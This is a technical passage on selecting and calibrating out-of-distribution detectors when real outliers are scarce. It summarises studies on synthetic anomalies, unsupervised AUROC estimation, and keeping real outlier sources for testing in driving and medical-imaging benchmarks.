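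A team choosing between detectors can use synthetic outliers in place of a labelled test. Fung, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data*, using ten pre-trained networks and a nearest-neighbour score. They made synthetic anomalies from as few as ten normal images, either by blending two images inside a diffusion model or by pasting a patch of an image elsewhere in the same image. For comparison, they used real photographs from Tiny ImageNet.

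Each kind of outlier was used to choose a network for each task, and the chosen network was then tested on real anomalies. The tasks covered bird species, flower species and two sets of industrial products with defects. The table shows the average AUROC (%) on the hardest type of anomaly in each task.

| How they chose the network | Birds | Flowers | MVTec-AD (products) | VisA (products) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
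| Always the largest | 65.3 | 95.6 | 71.6 | 63.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 67.4 | 96.6 | 71.6 | 63.6 |
| Diffusion images | 73.7 | 96.7 | 67.0 | 64.3 |
| Pasted patches | 74.3 | 94.5 | 67.8 | 67.4 |
| Best possible choice | 82.6 | 99.0 | 78.5 | 75.2 |

Synthetic anomalies were a much better guide than real photographs for birds, but on MVTec-AD they did worse than choosing the largest network. The Tiny ImageNet photographs were so unlike the normal images that most networks detected them almost perfectly, so the results couldn't show which network was best. If the seller provides a sample, a team can check for this problem before paying for a dataset. If every candidate setting scores close to 100% on the sample, the dataset won't help to choose among them.

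The same difficulty arises when detecting faults from sound. *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025), which studies noises inside electric vehicles, lists injecting synthetic faults as one way to choose a model when only healthy recordings are available. It warns that this may lead to a poor choice if real faults differ greatly from the injected ones.

Another approach estimates performance from the unlabelled inputs a deployed detector receives. Zhang, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection*, noticed that a detector's scores on mixed data usually form two humps, one for normal inputs and one for outliers. The farther apart the humps are, the better the detector is working. Their method has four steps:

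1. Fit a bell curve to the scores of held-out normal images.
2. Use it to divide the unlabelled inputs into presumed normal inputs and presumed outliers.
3. Compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each group's scores, and from them the separation $G = (\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$.
4. Convert $G$ into a predicted AUROC with a straight-line fit, made beforehand on labelled datasets.

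Zhang, Deng and Zheng fitted their AUROC predictor on 150 outlier datasets and tested it on 50 others, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. For four detectors, the typical error in the predicted AUROC was between 3.6 and 4.1 points. An error of that size is small enough to notice a detector failing in a new environment, but larger than the 2.4-point gain in the worked example. The errors might partly cancel when a team compares two detectors on the same inputs, but the researchers leave that comparison to future work.

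The method also works less well when one group greatly outnumbers the other. The link between $G$ and performance stayed strong for ratios between 1:10 and 10:1, whereas the rarity example has 999 normal inputs for every outlier. The initial fit uses 150 labelled outlier datasets, and a team with that many would already have plenty of real outliers.

### Whether to calibrate or test with scarce outliers

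A team with only one real source is usually better off keeping it for testing. If it calibrates on that source, it cannot find out whether the detector works on anything else. By calibrating on noise or held-out classes instead, the team can use the real source to detect serious failures. For example, the seven-parameter detector PLF performed close to chance on handwritten digits after it was tuned on noise, and no test on noise would have revealed this.

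Splitting the source in half between tuning and testing is a poor compromise. With 150 test outliers instead of 300, a test with no misses limits the miss rate only to 2%, and the result describes a source the detector was tuned on. The split is also unlikely to be worthwhile for a detector with one parameter, since tuning on real outliers usually changed such detectors' scores by a point or less on ImageNet-1K.

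Researchers working on driving mostly follow this rule, because real road hazards are rare. *ClimaOoD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists five real test sets with between 60 and 1,203 images each, four of them recorded only in clear weather. Two of the five are built from others on the list, so there are about three independent sources. The paper therefore uses 10,230 generated street scenes in six kinds of weather for training and keeps the real sets for testing.

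One of the four detectors improved from 78.3% to 81.3% average precision on RoadAnomaly. That set has only 60 images, so a three-point gain is weak evidence by itself, though the other detectors mostly improved too. Splitting the 60 images between calibration and testing would have weakened the evidence further.

Ilyas and colleagues also kept every real obstacle for testing, and their results suggest that a team may do better to add more normal data. They added street photographs from Cityscapes, which comes from the same country and camera set-up as the LostAndFound test set, with synthetic outliers painted in. Average precision on LostAndFound rose by 3.3 and 4.3 points for two of their detectors and fell by 1.3 points for the third.

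They also found that synthetic outliers made the detector worse at its main task. Average precision on normal objects fell from 40.4% without them to 40.0% with a quarter of them and 38.7% with all of them. Most of the drop was in rare classes that the method had painted over, such as bicycles, which fell from 35.8% to 32.3%. A team that adds real outliers to training should check each normal class in the same way.

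In medicine, privacy limits the normal data as well as the outliers. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) assembled 14 datasets of tissue slides, surgical videos and brain scans, and tested 24 post-hoc detectors on them. They split each outlier dataset into a tuning part and a test part, so the detectors weren't tuned on the test images themselves, though they were tuned on images from the same source. The detectors that did best on ordinary photographs did not reliably do best on medical images, so a hospital can't substitute OpenOOD's rankings for its own test.

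Gutbrod and colleagues want detectors to flag shifted normal images, because a classifier trained on little medical data may perform poorly on them. In their surgical benchmark, the normal frames have no smoke and the shifted frames have medium or heavy smoke. A team has to decide whether it wants alarms on shifted inputs before it counts those alarms as false.

Testing medical outliers with and without their artefacts can make a small set of images more informative. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained models on images without artefacts, then tested them on images with artefacts and on copies with the artefacts removed by hand. Each pair differs only in the artefact, so differences between hospitals or scanners can't affect the comparison. The results showed that an artefact can make a model more confident, which would defeat a detector that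 relies on low confidence.

A detector can learn from the unlabelled images a hospital receives in use instead of from collected outliers, but *Iterative Deployment Exposure for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) found that this is not a safe default. In its benchmark, which includes medical images, four of the methods did no better on average than a Mahalanobis detector that uses no outliers, although the best method clearly did better. The hospital would still need a labelled test to choose between them.

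Using real outliers for calibration, rather than saving them all for testing, makes more sense when the team knows which ones to expect, as with the bird camera's squirrels, or when it has enough sources to rotate them and still hold one out for the final test. After that test, the team can add the held-out source to the calibration data for the deployed detector. The published result then describes the earlier version, and the team will need a new source to test the next round of changes.
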